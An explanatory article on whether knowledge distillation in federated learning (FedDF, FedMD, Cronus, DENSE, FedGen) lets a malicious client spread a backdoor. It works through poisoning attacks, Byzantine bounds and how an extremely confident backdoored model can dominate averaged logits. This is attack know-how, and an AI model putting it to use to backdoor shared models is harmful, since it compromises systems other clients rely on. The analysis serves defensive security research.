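# How Knowledge Distillation Can Spread Backdoors in Federated and Ensemble Learning

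## Federated learning, knowledge distillation and backdoors

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many clients, such as phones or hospitals, each of which keeps its own data. Each client trains the model on its private data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the clients' models into a shared global model, usually by averaging their parameters. In some systems, the server also trains the global model to imitate the combined predictions of the clients' models, a step called ensemble distillation. A dishonest client may send a model with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give an answer chosen by the attacker whenever an input contains a certain pattern. Most defences inspect the parameters that clients send, but distillation works on predictions. This raises the question of whether the global model can acquire a backdoor that was not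 detectable in any client's update.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning with phones in mind. Typed messages and private photographs are good training material for a keyboard or a photo app, and they are also what people least want copied to a data centre. The method that the Google team proposed, federated averaging (FedAvg), runs in rounds:

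1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters $w_t$, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output.
2. Each selected client $k$ goes on training from $w_t$ on its own $n_k$ examples, changing the parameters in small steps that lower the error. It ends with parameters $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client sends these back or, what comes to the same thing, sends its update $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
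4. The server averages the results, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples.

With $S_t$ for the set of selected clients and $n$ for the number of examples they hold together, the new global model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k .$$

If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their updates count for 10, 30 and 60 per cent.

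Averaging the parameters of neural networks need not produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits. The average of two networks was a bad model if they had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network. FedAvg relies on this, since every client in a round starts from the same $w_t$.

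Training examples never leave the client. The server receives only parameters, so it cannot directly check what a client trained on or how. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that this is by design, and that existing frameworks did not verify that a client had trained correctly. Updates can still leak some private information. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model that takes word counts as input, where the non-zero entries of an update show exactly which words the user typed. To prevent such leaks, some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server and therefore also hides a malicious update.

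*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 federated learning platforms. All 14 offer FedAvg, but only four of the nine industrial ones list secure aggregation. On the other five, a server could in principle inspect each client's update separately. Plain ensemble distillation needs the individual client models in any case, because the server has to run each one to get its predictions.

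### Learning from another model's outputs

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name and its usual form. An image classifier computes one raw score for each class, its logit $z_i$. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

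$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)} .$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the logits for "truck", "car" and "cat" are 6, 3 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 95, 5 and 0.2 per cent, and at $T=3$ they are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The order of the classes stays the same, but the higher temperature makes the probabilities of the unlikely ones large enough to influence the student's training.

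Such probabilities are called soft labels, while "truck" alone is a hard label. Soft labels hold more information because the teacher's small probabilities show which mistakes are more plausible. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier will hardly ever mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

The student processes the same inputs as the teacher, and training reduces the distance between the two sets of probabilities. The standard measure of that distance, which Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation*, also give as the basic distillation loss, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

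$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p$ stands for the teacher's soft labels and $q$ for the student's, both at the same temperature. It is zero when the two agree and grows large when the student gives little probability to a class that the teacher rates highly. The slope of this loss with respect to the student's logit for class $i$ is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. Each training step therefore pushes a logit up where the student's probability is below the teacher's, and down where it is above.

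That expression does not include the correct answer. When true labels are available, developers can add a second term that uses them, and Hinton and colleagues found that this helps. Distillation also works without labels, but the student is then trained only to match the teacher, including its mistakes.

According to *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), researchers often leave the temperature at 1 when distilling language models, whereas those working on image models have studied it at length.

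Soft labels can transfer a lot of information from one network to another. In one of Hinton and colleagues' tests, a small network made 146 errors on handwritten digits when it trained on hard labels. It made 74 when it also had to match the soft labels of a larger network, which itself made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the distillation data. The student did badly on 3s at first, mainly because the constant it added to the score for that class was much too low. After they corrected this constant, the student recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set, although its training data contained none.

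That result shows that a student can pick up a teacher's behaviour on a kind of input missing from the distillation data. This matters for backdoors because a server's distillation data will not normally contain the attacker's pattern. It is less clear how far the result applies to backdoors, because a 3 shares its curves with the 2s and 8s that the student saw, while a coloured patch in the corner of a photograph may have nothing in common with the distillation data.

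### Why a server distils many models into one

A student can also learn from several teachers at once, by imitating their average. The case for averaging rests on an identity from 1994 that Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, take as their starting point. Let $m$ models predict a number whose true value is $y$, let $q_i$ be the prediction of model $i$, and let $\bar q$ be the mean prediction. Then

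$$(\bar q - y)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m (q_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m (q_i - \bar q)^2 .$$

When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its squared error equals their average squared error minus a term for how much they disagree. That term is never negative, so the ensemble is never worse than its average member, though it can be worse than its best one. For example, if the true value is 1 and two models predict 0.9 and 0.5, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Their mean prediction is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. Wood and colleagues prove a matching identity for classifiers combined by averaging their logits, with cross-entropy (the usual training loss for classification) as the error.

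In practice, ensembles of neural networks often beat every member. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, trained ten networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The networks differed only in the random numbers used in training. Individually they reached 71.7 per cent accuracy on average, with a spread of less than half a point, and averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 76.9 per cent. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a picture usually has several features that identify its class, and that each network learns only some of them, depending on its random start. They found no gain on artificial data without this structure. Clients in a federated system also train on different data, which is another source of disagreement between their models.

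Keeping the whole ensemble is costly, however. Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*, note that the server would have to store every model it received and run all of them for each prediction, which is impractical with many clients. Federated learning also needs a single model to send out at the start of the next round. Distillation supplies one. In FedDF, the algorithm that Lin and colleagues propose, the server computes the clients' average soft labels for an input $x$,

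$$\bar p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m z^k(x)\Big),$$

and trains the global model to lower $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p(x) \,\|\, q(x))$, where $z^k(x)$ are the logits of client $k$'s model and $q(x)$ the global model's own probabilities. The inputs need no labels. They can be public data, pictures from another domain or synthetic images, so the server still does not touch private examples.

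The
 share of the ensemble's gain that a distilled student retains varies. On a speech recognition task, Hinton and colleagues measured 58.9 per cent accuracy for one network, 61.1 for ten averaged and 60.8 for a single distilled student, which therefore retained about 86 per cent of the gain. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the student reached 73.7 per cent accuracy and retained about two-fifths of the gain.

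Distillation also lets clients in a federated system use different network designs. Averaging parameters requires every client to run the same design, as the survey *Federated Distillation* (Li, Gou and colleagues, 2024) points out. Predictions have the same form whatever network produced them, so a cheap phone and a hospital workstation can take part with models of different sizes.

### What a backdoor is

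A backdoored classifier might sort small photographs into ten classes, including "truck". It labels cats as cats and ships as ships, but it labels any picture with a small grey square in the corner as "truck". The square is the trigger and "truck" is the target.

An attacker who trains such a model has two aims: correct answers on clean inputs, and the target on triggered ones. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, write both into one training objective, whose core is

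$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big[\, \ell\big(f(x_k),\, y_k\big) + \lambda\, \ell\big(f(x'_k),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) \Big].$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_k$ is a picture with true label $y_k$, and $x'_k$ is the same picture with the trigger added. The function $\ell$ measures error, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the backdoor relative to ordinary accuracy.

Each aim has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on ordinary test inputs. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the target. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) counts only inputs misclassified as the target, which in the example excludes real trucks. Either figure means little without the other, because a broken model that answers "truck" to everything has an attack success rate of 100 per cent, and a clean accuracy of 10 per cent if the classes are equally common.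 An attack success rate slightly above zero does not prove that a model has a backdoor, since a clean model also mistakes a few vans for trucks.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that a model with a backdoor can stay accurate on clean images while giving the attacker's chosen answer on images with the trigger. They gave a digit classifier a backdoor triggered by a single bright pixel, in 90 versions, one for each pairing of a true digit with a false one. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the model gave the attacker's digit on at least 99.91 per cent of triggered images. In a harder test, with American road signs, the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. More than 90 per cent of the stop signs with a sticker were classified as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87.1 and 90.2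 per cent, against 90.0 per cent for a network without a backdoor. A buyer who tested these models on ordinary pictures would have found little or nothing wrong, because those pictures contain no trigger.

Gu and colleagues also retrained the backdoored road-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The trigger still reduced its accuracy from 74.9 to 61.6 per cent, so part of the backdoor survived. The same trigger reduced the accuracy of a network trained without the backdoor by only 2.5 percentage points. However, the retrained network had kept most of the old layers, including neurons that respond to the trigger. A student that learns only from outputs does not inherit those neurons, so this experiment does not show whether distillation would transfer the backdoor.

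A trigger can be an ordinary feature of a scene rather than something the attacker adds to a picture. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a model that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird.

### Backdoors and untargeted poisoning

Backdoor attacks are a type of poisoning, the general name for attacks on training. The US standards institute NIST (2025) divides these attacks by their effect. Untargeted poisoning, which NIST calls an availability attack, degrades a model on all inputs until it is useless. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a small number of chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes them on any input that contains the trigger.

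Backdoors are harder to detect than untargeted poisoning. According to NIST, routine monitoring of accuracy usually exposes untargeted poisoning because the drop is large. In a federated system, every client receives the damaged model and can notice the drop. A successful backdoor barely changes accuracy on clean data, so a server that tests each new global model on ordinary data would miss it.

In research on both kinds, a Byzantine client is one that may send the server anything, whether through malice or a fault. Chen and colleagues use "Byzantine attack" more narrowly, to mean only untargeted poisoning.

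Both attacks are harder to mount in a real system than in many published experiments, which often place a fixed number of malicious clients in every round. A real server picks its clients at random. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server selects ten of 100 clients per round, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to have at least four malicious clients in a round with 99 per cent probability. When they repeated well-known attacks under more realistic conditions, several lost their effect or visibly harmed accuracy on ordinary inputs.

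Accuracy tests miss a working backdoor, so many defences for federated learning examine the clients' updates. For instance, robust aggregation rules discard or down-weight clients whose parameters look unusual. Only three of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues compared list such a rule.

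## Three routes from a client to the global model

In federated averaging, a client can influence the global model only through the parameters it sends. Distillation adds two more routes. The client's predictions become part of the soft labels that the student learns to match, and in some systems the clients' models also help determine the inputs on which the student trains. A backdoor might therefore reach the global model by the parameter, prediction or data route, and many systems have more than one of these routes.

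Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, compare parameters and predictions as ways to disrupt training. Parameters are unbounded, so a single client that knows what the others sent can set a plain average to any value. Predictions are probabilities that add up to one, and they affect the global model only through the student's training. These limits matter most when a client wants to ruin the model, and may matter less for a backdoor, since the attacker wants predictions on ordinary inputs to stay the same.

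### FedDF, step by step

FedDF, the algorithm from Lin and colleagues, opens both the parameter route and the prediction route. When all clients use the same architecture, or network design, a round goes as follows:

1. The server and a random set $S_t$ of $m$ clients carry out a round of federated averaging from the global model $w_t$. The student starts from the resulting average, $v_0 = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n} w_{t+1}^k$.
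2. The server draws a batch of unlabelled inputs $x$ and computes the ensemble's soft labels $\bar p(x)$ from the clients' averaged logits.
3. It adjusts the student so that its probabilities move closer to those soft labels:

$$v_j = v_{j-1} - \eta\, \frac{\partial}{\partial v_{j-1}}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p(x) \,\|\, q(x; v_{j-1})\big).$$

4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to $N$ times. The final student $v_N$ becomes the new global model $w_{t+1}$.

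Here $q(x; v)$ are the student's probabilities and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. In most of Lin and colleagues' image experiments, eight of 20 clients took part in each round. The server used batches of 128 images and made at most 10,000 adjustments. It stopped early based only on clean accuracy, if accuracy on a validation set had not improved for 1,000 adjustments.

The student therefore starts as the model that FedAvg would have sent out, and distillation then trains it further. If averaging alone would have given the global model a backdoor, the student has that backdoor before it is trained on any soft labels.

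The two averages also weight clients differently. Step 1 counts each client in proportion to its examples, while step 2 counts all clients equally. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, the smallest supplies 10 per cent of the parameters but a third of the logits. (Lin and colleagues' algorithm has this weighting, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the starting point as a uniform average.)

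A server could close the parameter route by starting the student from the previous round's global model instead of the average of the clients' models, but this lowers accuracy. Lin and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the clients' data differed moderately, the student reached 80.4 per cent accuracy starting from the average and 74.1 per cent starting from the previous model. When the data differed strongly, it reached 71.8 and 62.9 per cent. With twice as much local training, the gap narrowed to between five and seven points. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy will therefore start from the average.

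So finding a backdoor in a FedDF global model does not show that distillation put it there. Researchers have to measure the attack success rate at least twice, once after averaging and once after distillation. Lin and colleagues plotted ordinary accuracy at both points. Even two measurements show only the net effect of distillation, which might weaken a backdoor that came from averaging while also passing on some of it from the teacher.

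Clients cannot use the data route in FedDF, because the server takes its inputs from an existing dataset or from an image generator that was finished before federated training began and does not change afterwards. However, whoever built the generator, or a foundation model used in its place, might have tampered with it.

Suppose one of eight clients with equal amounts of data has a model that predicts "truck" when a picture contains the grey square. The client's update makes up an eighth of the change from $w_t$ to $v_0$. During distillation, its model's logits make up an eighth of every average, but the server uses ordinary pictures without the square, so anything the student learns about the square at this stage must come from the model's logits for those pictures. At the start of the next round, the server sends the finished student to the clients it selects, and they train from it rather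 than from their own earlier models. Over time, every client receives a global model that the malicious client has influenced through both its update and its logits.

The honest clients then train this model on their own data, and their trained models become the next round's teachers. If the backdoor survives this training, several teachers have it, even though only one client is malicious.

### Clients with different architectures

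Because parameter averaging works only within one architecture, FedDF keeps a separate student for each. Each student starts from the averaged parameters of the clients that share its architecture, but learns from the logits of all the clients. Lin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR images with 21 clients, divided evenly among three architectures: ResNet-20, ResNet-32 and ShuffleNetV2.

A backdoored ResNet-20 client can influence the ResNet-20 student through both its weights and its predictions, but it can reach the other two students only through its predictions. If the grey square then triggers the backdoor in the ShuffleNetV2 model, distillation must have passed it on. FedDF with mixed architectures is therefore a cleaner test of distillation's role than the standard version.

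They also make the parameter route stronger within each group. The server selected 40 per cent of the clients per round, or about eight, which leaves two or three for each architecture. If it selects only one ResNet-20 client, the "average" is that client's own model, and the ResNet-20 student starts as an exact copy of it. With eight clients drawn at random from the 21, this happens to any given architecture in about 12 per cent of rounds. Such small groups also leave a server that checks for unusual parameters with very few models to compare.

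### When clients send only predictions

Other systems never upload parameters. Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, had hospitals and businesses in mind that want to design their own models and keep the details secret. Everyone has access to a labelled public dataset, on which each participant trains before turning to its private data. After that, each round has five steps:

1. Each participant runs its model on the public data and sends the class scores to the server.
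2. The server averages the scores for each input.
3. Each participant downloads the averages.
4. It trains its own model to match them.
5. It trains for a few more passes on its private data.

Li and Wang's method has no global model. In their experiments, ten participants, each with a different network, exchanged logits on 5,000 randomly chosen public images per round.

*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) uses unlabelled public data instead. Participants first train alone, then send soft labels for the public inputs. The server combines these labels using a rule that discards outlying predictions, and each participant trains on its private data and the newly labelled public data. Here too, accuracy is lower than when participants share parameters. Without any attack, the average Cronus model reached 80.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 88.4 per cent for FedAvg and 66.8 per cent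 for participants training alone.

FedDistill, the protocol that Roux and colleagues study, does have a global model. The server sends its parameters to the clients, which train them on private data but return only predictions on unlabelled public inputs. The server averages these predictions and trains the global model on them. Parameters travel down to the clients but never back up. (Lin and colleagues discuss a different method, also called FedDistill, in which the server works with the clients' full models.)

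In all three systems the parameter route is closed, but the server also cannot examine the clients' models, so it cannot use defences that inspect updates. It cannot test a model on inputs it chooses, or check that the predictions came from a model. Roux and colleagues therefore assume that a Byzantine client can send any probabilities it likes for each public input. A FedDF client has less freedom because it must send one model, and the server computes that model's predictions.

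How a backdoor would reach the other clients depends on the protocol. In FedMD, the backdoored participant contributes a tenth of the average scores on 5,000 ordinary images, and the other nine train their own models to match those averages. They never receive its parameters or any model derived from them, so the backdoor can reach them only through the shared predictions, and their later training on private data may weaken it. Cronus works similarly, except that participants train on public and private data at once, and the filter may have removed some of the backdoored participant's predictions. In FedDistill, the backdoor must first pass through the predictions into the global model, which the server then sends to every client.

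Chang and colleagues argue that participants are safer learning from shared predictions than overwriting their parameters with those of a global model. This is plausible, since a participant that keeps its own model does not directly copy a backdoor from the global one. However, they tested Cronus against untargeted poisoning, so their results do not show how well it stops backdoors. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2026), a systematic review, found that only 6 per cent of the studies it covered considered poisoning, backdoors or Byzantine clients. Many studies presented distillation itself as a protection, partly because it avoids sharing parameters, but few supported this by comparing attack success rates.

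### When the clients' models shape the distillation data

All the systems described so far need suitable inputs, which can be hard to find. Li and colleagues consider it crucial that public data resemble the clients' private data, which is hard to ensure when nobody may look at the private data. Data-free systems avoid this problem by training a generator, a network that turns random numbers into artificial inputs. The server trains the generator using the clients' models, which opens the data route.

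In *DENSE* (2021), each client trains its model to completion and uploads it once. The server never averages the parameters, so the clients may use different architectures. It gives the generator random noise and a randomly chosen label $y$, and the generator produces an image $\hat x$. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathrm{CE}\big(\bar z(\hat x),\, y\big) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BN}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}},$$

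where CE is cross-entropy and $\bar z$ stands for the clients' average logits. The first term rewards images that the ensemble classifies as $y$. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BN}}$ rewards images that produce internal signals with the same means and variances that the clients' networks recorded during their own training. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}}$ applies only where the student and the ensemble choose different classes, and it rewards images on which their probabilities are far apart. The server alternates between improving the generator and distilling the ensemble into the student on the generated images.

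A client's model influences all three terms. Suppose that one of the five clients in a DENSE system has the grey-square backdoor and that the generator has to make a "truck". The generator can lower its loss by producing shapes that resemble a truck, but it might also do so by producing something like the grey square, if the backdoored model responds strongly enough to raise the average logit for "truck". The disagreement term could also favor such an image, because a student without the backdoor would classify it differently from the ensemble. The distillation data would then contain the trigger together with its target, even though nobody had put a triggered picture there.

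A generator that produced the trigger would remove the main obstacle to a backdoor in FedDF or FedMD, where the distillation data normally contain no trigger. Whether a generator does so depends on how much one client can move the average and on whether training happens to reach that pattern. The server could inspect the generated images, but the ones shown in *DENSE* look little like real photographs, so a suspicious patch would be hard to notice. Dropping every term in the generator's loss except cross-entropy would reduce the clients' influence on the data but also make the student less accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 62.2 to 53.1 per cent when the generator was trained this way.

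DENSE needs only one round, after which the server can give the finished model to everyone. With more rounds, the clients would also train from it, as in FedDF. *Towards One-shot Federated Learning* (2025) reports that most methods that combine trained models in a single round use the same two stages, a generator followed by distillation. *Provable Sparse Inversion and Token Relabel Enhanced One-shot Federated Learning with ViTs* (2026) still describes existing data-free methods this way.

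*Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Zhu, Hong and Zhou, 2021) introduced FedGen. Clients upload their parameters and label counts, and the server averages the parameters into a global model. The server also trains a generator, but this one produces features, the internal signals that a network's final prediction layer receives, instead of images. It generates features that the clients' prediction layers, on average, assign to a chosen label. The server sends the global model and the generator to the clients, which use the generated features as extra training examples. Distillation therefore takes place on the clients, which train on the chosen labels instead of the ensemble's soft labels.

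A backdoored FedGen client can influence the others through the averaged parameters and through the generator. The generator alone probably cannot pass on a visual trigger, because its examples train only the prediction layer. To respond to a grey square, a network also needs earlier layers that turn the square into the right features, and those would have to come through the parameter average. Zhu and colleagues cite backdoors as one reason for a variant in which clients upload only their prediction layers. This would prevent the earlier layers from spreading, but a malicious client could still influence which features the others learn to associate with "truck".

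The generator can stay on the server, as it does in *FedZKT* (2021) to spare weak devices the work. The data route also works when clients don't upload their parameters. *Data-Free Black-Box Federated Learning via Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimation* (Ma, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proposes FedZGE, in which the server sends artificial inputs to the clients and receives only their predictions. The server compares the predictions for slightly different inputs to estimate how to change the generator. A client therefore still influences both the soft labels and the inputs.

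### The designs compared

The table assumes the server does not use secure aggregation, which would hide each client's contribution. "Any input" means the server has the client's model and can run it on any data it chooses.

| Design | What a client sends | What the server can inspect | Open routes | What other clients receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Parameters | Parameters; predictions on any input | Parameters | Global model |
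| FedDF, one architecture | Parameters | Parameters; predictions on any input | Parameters and predictions | Global model |
| FedDF, several architectures | Parameters | Predictions on any input; parameters, but comparable only within an architecture | Predictions to all students; parameters only to the student with the same architecture | Global model for their architecture |
| FedMD | Class scores on public data | Those scores | Predictions | Average scores |
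| Cronus | Soft labels on public data | Those soft labels | Predictions | Filtered average of the soft labels |
| FedDistill | Soft labels on public data | Those soft labels | Predictions | Global model |
| DENSE | Parameters, usually once | Parameters; predictions on any input; generated images | Predictions and data | Global model |
| FedGen | Parameters and label counts | Parameters; predictions on any input; generated features | Parameters and data | Global model and generator |
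| FedZGE | Predictions on generated inputs | Those predictions; generated inputs | Predictions and data | Generated inputs and model outputs |

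## How much a minority of teachers can change an averaged prediction

Distillation limits how far a dishonest client can change the global model, because each client's predictions are bounded and make up only a small part of an average. Roux and colleagues derived a formal bound from this and tested it against attacks meant to ruin the global model. Their work is the strongest case for distillation as a protection, but it depends on how the server averages the predictions. Their tests also measured only accuracy, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged.

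### The honest and the Byzantine share

In FedDistill, each client sends the server its probabilities for a set of public inputs. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the clients, less than half, is Byzantine. For an input $x$, let $\bar Y_H(x)$ be the honest clients' mean prediction and $\bar Y_B(x)$ the Byzantine clients' mean prediction. The server's average is then

$$\bar Y(x) = (1-\alpha)\,\bar Y_H(x) + \alpha\,\bar Y_B(x).$$

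Ideally, the server would train on $\bar Y_H$ alone, but it does not know which clients are honest. The average it uses differs from $\bar Y_H$ by $\alpha(\bar Y_B - \bar Y_H)$. Two sets of probabilities are at most $\sqrt 2$ apart, when each gives probability 1 to a different class, so the error is at most $\alpha\sqrt 2$. The probability of any single class can change by at most $\alpha$, so one Byzantine client out of 20 can raise the average probability of "truck" by at most 0.05.

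An average of parameters has no such limit. If 19 clients send the value 1 for some parameter, a twentieth client that knows this can make the average 5 by sending 81.

The limit on predictions carries over to the student's training. The slope of the distillation loss depends on the gap between the student's probabilities and the soft labels, so a small error in the soft labels causes a proportionally small error in the slope. Roux and colleagues write this as

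$$\big\|\nabla_w \mathcal L(w,\bar Y_H) - \nabla_w \mathcal L(w,\bar Y)\big\| \;\le\; C\,\alpha\,\big\|\bar Y_H - \bar Y_B\big\| \;\le\; \sqrt 2\, C\,\alpha .$$

Here $w$ are the student's parameters, and the gradient $\nabla_w \mathcal L$ contains the slope of the loss with respect to each of them. The factor $C$ measures how much the student's outputs change when its parameters change. It depends on the student and the public inputs, but not on what the clients send.

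When the student has finished training on the mixed soft labels and the gradient of its loss on them is zero, the gradient of its loss on the honest labels is therefore at most $\sqrt 2\,C\alpha$. A small gradient means that the honest loss is nearly flat at that point, but the loss of a neural network can be flat in many places that are far apart. So the theorem doesn't prove Roux and colleagues' description of the student as close to one that the server could have reached with honest labels alone. The bound also doesn't give a figure for accuracy, because $C$ has no fixed size.

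A simpler calculation shows when a minority can change the most likely class. Suppose the honest clients on average give "cat" the probability $p_1$ and "dog" the probability $p_2$, and all the Byzantine clients give "dog" probability 1. "Dog" overtakes "cat" if

$$p_1 - p_2 < \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The right-hand side is about 0.05 for 1 client in 20, 0.11 for 1 in 10 and 0.82 for 9 in 20. A single client can therefore change the answer only when the honest clients are nearly undecided, but nine in 20 can change it unless the honest clients are very sure.

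### Accuracy under attack

Roux and colleagues tested this with 20 clients over ten rounds. One of their datasets was CINIC-10, a larger collection of small photographs with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. In a simple comparison, Byzantine clients sent random noise as their parameters in FedAvg and random labels as their predictions in FedDistill. FedAvg's accuracy collapsed with two Byzantine clients, while FedDistill's fell by only about three percentage points with nine, even though all nine sent the same random label for each image.

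They then designed two attacks specifically for FedDistill. In one, the Byzantine clients choose the class that the honest clients consider least likely. In the other, they choose the class least similar to the honest clients' answer, such as "dog" for a ship. The table shows the global model's accuracy, in per cent, when nine of the 20 clients were Byzantine and the server used a plain average.

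| Dataset | All clients honest | Random label | Least likely class | Least similar class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 54.6 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7 | 84.6 | 73.4 | 68.4 |

The damage on CINIC-10 ranges from three to 34 percentage points across attacks, even though the Byzantine share and the upper limit of $\sqrt 2\,C\alpha$ are the same in each. This is likely because some attacks mislabel images more consistently than others. Random labels for similar images largely cancel out during training, but a student can learn a consistent rule, such as labeling ships as dogs. This matters for backdoors because a backdoor is also a consistent rule.

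The attackers had some advantages. They made up nine of the 20 clients and saw the honest predictions before sending their own. The similarity-based attack also used a separate, already trained model to work out which classes resemble each other. Roux and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and treat the result as an upper limit. Robust rules for combining predictions, including the geometric median, Cronus and their own ExpGuard, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

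Other conditions favoured the defence. All the honest clients had data from the same distribution, so their predictions tended to agree. In many federated systems the clients' data differ, so the top two classes in the honest clients' averaged prediction will be close more often. If 19 honest clients on average give "cat" 0.40 and "dog" 0.36, one Byzantine client is enough to put "dog" ahead. The server also restarted the student from random parameters in each round, because poor predictions from the early rounds otherwise did lasting harm. A FedDF student starts from the average of the clients' parameters, so the results do not show that FedDF is equally resistant.

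Three other papers from 2024 tested attacks on systems in which clients share logits. In *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), malicious clients reordered their logits so that a wrong class came first. When 30 per cent of the 50 clients were malicious, average accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, fell from 78.7 to 58.2 per cent. Sending only zeros lowered accuracy slightly more, to 55.4 per cent, so the reordering itself may not have mattered much.

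*Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, soon cast doubt on that result. When the team repeated the attack in a very similar set-up, accuracy on SVHN fell only from 66.5 to 65.8 per cent. A new version that also set the size of the false logits lowered accuracy to 40.1 per cent on SVHN, and from 53.2 to 31.2 per cent on CINIC-10. The two papers report such different results for the same attack that their exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the second paper's comparison suggests that the size of the false logits matters more than their order.

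Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, also enlarged the false logits. They tested FedMD, FedDF and DS-FL on handwritten digits. With 30 per cent of clients malicious, accuracy fell in all three systems, but least in FedDF. Yu and colleagues attribute FedDF's smaller drop partly to the softmax function. This is doubtful because FedDF applies softmax only after averaging, when a very large logit has already shifted the average.

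### Averaging logits and averaging probabilities

Roux and colleagues' bound assumes that the server averages probabilities. In FedDF, Lin and colleagues average the logits, which are raw scores with no upper limit, and then convert the average into probabilities. FedMD and DENSE also average raw scores.

Suppose ten clients classify a picture of a cat with a grey square in the corner, and the classes are "cat", "truck" and "ship". The nine honest models ignore the square and give the logits $(5, 0, 0)$. The backdoored model gives $(0, L, 0)$. If the server averages the logits, it gets

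$$\Big(\frac{9 \times 5}{10},\; \frac{L}{10},\; 0\Big) = (4.5,\; 0.1L,\; 0),$$

and "truck" wins as soon as $L$ exceeds 45.

If the server averages probabilities instead, each honest model contributes 0.987 for "cat" and 0.007 for each of the other classes. The backdoored model can contribute at most 1 for "truck", so the average for "truck" is at most $0.9 \times 0.007 + 0.1 \times 1$, or about 0.11. Raising $L$ further makes no difference. The table gives the ensemble's probability for "truck" under each rule.

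| $L$ | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.105 |
| 20 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| 45 | 0.497 | 0.106 |
| 60 | 0.816 | 0.106 |

When $L$ is below about 24, averaging logits gives "truck" a lower probability than averaging probabilities does. If logits are averaged, one backdoored model that is no more confident than the nine honest ones has little effect, but an extremely confident one can outweigh all nine. The value of $L$ needed to outweigh the honest models falls from 45 with one backdoored client out of ten to 20 with two and 7.5 with four.

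Research on combining forecasts explains the difference. In that field, averaging probabilities is called linear pooling, and averaging logits is called logarithmic pooling. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that logarithmic pooling amounts to taking the geometric mean of the forecasts and rescaling it so that the probabilities add up to one. A geometric mean is very sensitive to numbers close to zero. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.1 per cent and another gives it 50 per cent. The logarithmic pool is about 3 per cent, whereas the ordinary average is about 25 per cent.

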